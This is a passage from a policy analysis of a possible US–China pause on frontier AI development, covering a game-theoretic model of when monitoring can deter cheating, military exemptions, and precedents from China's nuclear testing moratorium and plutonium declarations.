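The window falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, in the model, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than cooperation is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring delays this point to month 31.8, close to the end of the planned 36-month pause. Doubling it rules out cooperation from the start, because the countries would need a window of almost 14 months and have only 12.

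If the leader needs a month to restart its programme, the last workable date moves earlier, to month 14.8. If both countries also commit to the same safety research, and can verify it, the date moves later, to month 25.5. A follower with as much computing power as the leader, but six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months. At the standard monitoring cost, those two countries could not reach an agreement.

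In Gan's model, a 32% chance of being caught is enough to make cheating unprofitable, so the agreement can work even though a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. If both countries spent the most they were willing to on monitoring at the start of the pause, a secret advance would still succeed about 51% of the time. A government that would tolerate only a 10% chance of this would need about 3.5 times as much monitoring as either country would pay for. Gallagher's point applies here, because a government cannot calculate which of these chances to accept.

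The dates deserve little weight. Gan calls the calibration illustrative and says the values placed on survival and strategic control are not based on evidence. In one variation, Gan uses the risks from the AI Futures Project's scenario, in which a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, and cooperation works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. The model also assumes that the follower wins something decisive by passing the frozen leader, but in the main example a leader that waited out the whole pause would still reach the final milestone first.

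Gan also leaves out what countries lose by revealing secrets to inspectors, which Coe and Vaynman think makes arms control rare. At a military site, this loss could be the largest drawback of all. If it were included, cooperation would probably end sooner, and an agreement might never start.

### Adding an unmonitored army

Gan does not model a military exemption, so its effect has to be inferred. That effect depends on whether the agreement allows the army to train frontier models.

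If the agreement forbids the army from training AI models but keeps inspectors out of military sites, foreign intelligence agencies would have to monitor those sites. At the start of the pause, deterrence requires an average of one finding every 31 months. Satellites and informants might achieve that for a large new site, but probably not for an existing site that changes customers. If they fell short, cheating would be worth the risk, and extra inspections at civilian sites would not change this.

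If the agreement allows army training, there is no breach to discover and the gap closes legally. Gan has a simplified formula for how long that would take, which assumes constant research speed:

catch-up time = ln(1 + *u*) / δ

Here *u* is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research. A catch-up time of 12 months corresponds to a *u* of about 3.9 and, in this version, a δ of about 13%.

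Suppose the army has a tenth of the country's computing power, as in the earlier illustration. Research speed in the model rises with the square root of computing power, so the army's own research would run at about 32% of the national speed. That raises *u* to about 12.3 and the catch-up time to almost 20 months, which is less than twice as long as the whole country would take and well within a three-year pause.

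This result probably overstates the danger because it depends on a small army programme absorbing the leader's methods as fast as the whole industry could, when many of those methods need large training runs. On the other hand, it leaves out growth in the army's computing power during the pause, which would speed up the programme's progress. Still, it suggests that a rival could tolerate narrow military systems and adapted older models much more easily than even a modest military programme at the frontier.

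### The nuclear testing moratorium

China has made a promise of this kind before. It announced in its *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1996) that it had carried out a nuclear test on 29 July and would stop testing from 30 July. According to the copy in the IAEA's *INFCIRC/522* (1996), China had by then built "a capable and effective nuclear self-defense force". The Clinton administration regretted the test and welcomed the moratorium in the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1996).

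China's 1996 moratorium on nuclear testing was a stronger promise than a civilian AI pause would be, since it applied directly to a weapons programme, but it had no inspectors. China signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty the same year, but the treaty allows on-site inspections only after it enters into force. That requires both China and the United States to ratify it, and neither has.

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the American under-secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had broken its promise (DiNanno, 2026, *CD/2498*). *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that he dated one test to 22 June 2020 and said that China had used decoupling to hide its explosions and had prepared for tests with yields of hundreds of tons. In 2019 the State Department had already said that China had probably carried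 out weapon-related tests or experiments in 2018, but it did not accuse China of violating the treaty.

On 17 February, Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, put the event at magnitude 2.75 and, according to OPB's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026), called the explosion "yield-producing". The treaty organisation's monitoring network had recorded two very small seismic events twelve seconds apart on the day of the alleged test. Its head, Robert Floyd, said that the network can detect explosions of about 500 tons or more, that these events were far smaller, and that the data could not establish their cause. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found a small signal from the region of Lop Nur, China's test site, that was consistent with either an explosion or an earthquake.

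Satellite images did not settle the question either. In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, Rodgers and Bermudez compared pictures of one tunnel area from March and June 2020 and saw no significant change. They note that China could have used another part of the site, or tested in that area without leaving a visible trace.

Decoupling could explain the weak signal, but the geology is disputed. Liang cites an American scientific review which found that a cavity in salt had once reduced the apparent size of an explosion by a factor of 70, and that a cavity in rock would reduce it by a factor of only 20 to 40. A 300-ton test would then look like one of about 4 tons in salt, or 8 to 15 tons in rock. Rodgers and Bermudez think the salt lake at Lop Nur suits the technique, but Liang says China's known tests there were in granite and other rock.

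Lin Jian, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, called the accusation "completely groundless" and said Washington was inventing a pretext to resume its own tests. He urged the United States to recommit to the moratorium.

Trump announced in October 2025 that the United States would resume nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. He said in a television interview, quoted in TWZ's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges*, that China was testing deep underground where nobody knew what was happening. The Washington Times (2026) reports that DiNanno presented the alleged Russian and Chinese tests as grounds for resuming American ones. The detailed public accusation therefore came after the policy DiNanno used it to justify, although officials may have seen the intelligence much earlier.

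The allegation may be true. *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), from the Polish research institute PISM, notes that no other government had confirmed it but that it fits earlier suspicions among independent experts. PISM also takes the lack of dissent from informed members of Congress as a sign that American agencies were confident. But it thinks the dispute is hard to resolve objectively because of the time that has passed since 2020 and the absence of inspections.

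The case is therefore weak evidence that China cheats, but much better evidence of how long an accusation can take when nobody can inspect. The public accusation came more than five and a half years after the alleged test. Under Gan's assumptions, a rival would have at most a year to respond to secret AI work. American agencies may have reached their conclusion long before the government published it, but a warning that took even half as long would come too late.

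The two sides could also disagree about what they had promised. The United States holds that the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans any explosion with a self-sustaining chain reaction, however small. Liang says that all the negotiating parties understood this, but Rodgers and Bermudez say that governments never agreed on a definition. A pause on "frontier development" would invite similar arguments over whether it covered post-training, or military work that made an old model much more capable.

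### The plutonium declarations

China's plutonium declarations are a closer parallel, because they never covered plutonium for weapons. In 1997 China and eight other countries agreed to guidelines under which each would publish its civilian plutonium stock every year through the IAEA. China's last public declaration put its civilian stock at about 41 kilograms at the end of 2016. China then stopped reporting and gave no public explanation. The guidelines were voluntary, so stopping did not break a treaty.

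In 2017 China began building a fast reactor at Xiapu, in Fujian province, and in 2020 it started a second one there. A fast reactor can produce more plutonium than it uses, some of it well suited to weapons. The Chinese government describes the reactors as civilian power plants and part of its plan to recycle nuclear fuel.

In its 2023 report on China's military, the Pentagon judged that Beijing would probably use such reactors, and the plants that process their fuel, to make plutonium for warheads. The public case rests on what the reactors could do and on the growth of China's arsenal at the time the declarations stopped. There is no public proof that plutonium from Xiapu has gone into a weapon. Chinese officials say the country's nuclear energy work is peaceful and that China meets its non-proliferation obligations.

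The missing declarations and the growing arsenal both fit Washington's complaint that China tells other countries too little, and their effects on American policy are hard to separate. SpaceWar reports that DiNanno said in his Geneva speech that China was on course for more than 1,000 warheads by 2030 and that its arsenal had "no transparency, no declarations". New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, had just expired. *The End of New START Requires A More Coherent Approach* (Kimball, 2026) quotes Secretary of State Marco Rubio as saying that true arms control was now impossible without China.

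Disclosure under a civilian AI pause can increase rivals' suspicion if it later stops. Suppose Beijing published figures on its commercial clusters for two years and then stopped. Even if nothing had changed inside the clusters, American officials would probably assume that the army had started using them. They would have some reason to, since they could not rule out military use from a cluster's civilian label any more than from a reactor's. A pause that began with fewer disclosures but made them binding might earn more trust.

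### How Beijing might judge an American exemption

Beijing would have its own doubts about an American pause that exempted the Pentagon. Dawn's *China sounds alarm over US military use of AI* (2026) reports that Jiang Bin, a Chinese defence ministry spokesman, warned on 11 March that unrestricted military use of AI could lead to "technological runaway". He compared the possible result to the film *The Terminator*.

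He was speaking during a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its Claude model for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon six months to do so. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, then declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain and barred military contractors from doing business with it. The Pentagon had cleared Grok, a rival model from Elon Musk's company, for classified use.

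Chinese officials could conclude that an American company's promises would not restrain the American military, because the US government had punished one supplier for setting limits and had another available. If Washington paused commercial training, they might expect the Pentagon to pay a more willing company to continue training in secret. American critics expect the PLA to do something similar with a company like Lantern.

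Beijing can also take some reassurance from the same dispute. According to Dawn, Claude was at that point the only frontier model running on the Pentagon's classified systems. If the Pentagon had built a comparable model itself, it would presumably have needed Anthropic less. An American pause that really stopped commercial training might therefore slow the Pentagon, for the same reason that a Chinese pause might slow the PLA.

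Jiang's statement is limited evidence of what Beijing believes. He was criticising a rival in public, and a month earlier, at the summit in Spain, a Chinese official had promised to press ahead with military AI. Jiang objected to how the American military used AI and did not mention the training of secret models. Chinese intelligence may have a very different view of classified American work.

Beijing would also know more about an American exemption than Washington would know about a Chinese one. Anthropic's refusal and the US government's response became public within days, while a Chinese supplier could hardly quarrel with the PLA so publicly. This openness might not earn the United States any trust, because much of what Beijing learned in March was alarming.

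### Whether two exemptions would cancel out

If both governments openly exempted their militaries, neither could accuse the other of cheating merely because military research continued. The 1963 test ban treaty worked this way. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed members to keep testing underground, which the United States did until 1992. The treaty did much to reduce radioactive fallout and lasted without the inspections that Washington and Moscow had disagreed about, but it did not stop either country from developing new warheads.

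A pause meant to protect jobs or keep dangerous models away from the public could work just as well if both countries exempted their militaries. But the exemptions would defeat a pause meant to prevent loss of control. In Gan's example, each country gains 1.5 by pausing instead of racing: 0.9 from a lower risk of catastrophe and 0.6 from saved development costs. Much of that gain would disappear if both militaries trained frontier models.

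The exemptions would also be unequal in practice. Colossus 2, a single American data centre, has more than half the computing power that ChinaTalk estimated for all of China. If each military could use a tenth of its country's chips, the Pentagon would have a far larger programme than the PLA. Beijing might then see the pause as a way to preserve the American lead.

Gan's model suggests that a military exemption favoring the leading country would weaken the agreement. When Gan raises that country's expected share of control after a race from 50% to 55%, the trailing country gains less from cooperating and has more reason to cheat. The last workable date falls from month 18.9 to month 10.8. An exemption that strengthened the Pentagon could shift expectations the same way, so an American negotiator who won a generous one might get a shorter pause.

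A fixed cap on both armies would be safer than a percentage, provided that each side could detect a breach. Rodgers and Bermudez suggest something similar for nuclear testing. If Trump insists on tests, they would permit very small ones, perhaps below 500 tons, with open monitoring and reciprocal visits to the American, Russian and Chinese test sites. In the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*, Kimball instead proposes technical talks on voluntary measures to detect and deter such tests. Either approach would require the PLA and the Pentagon to let foreigners see some of what happens at their sites.

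Without a cap, the exemptions would tend to grow. Each military could cite the other's suspected programme when it asked for more chips. Companies would have reason to support these requests, since a military contract would be the only legal way to finish a frontier training run.
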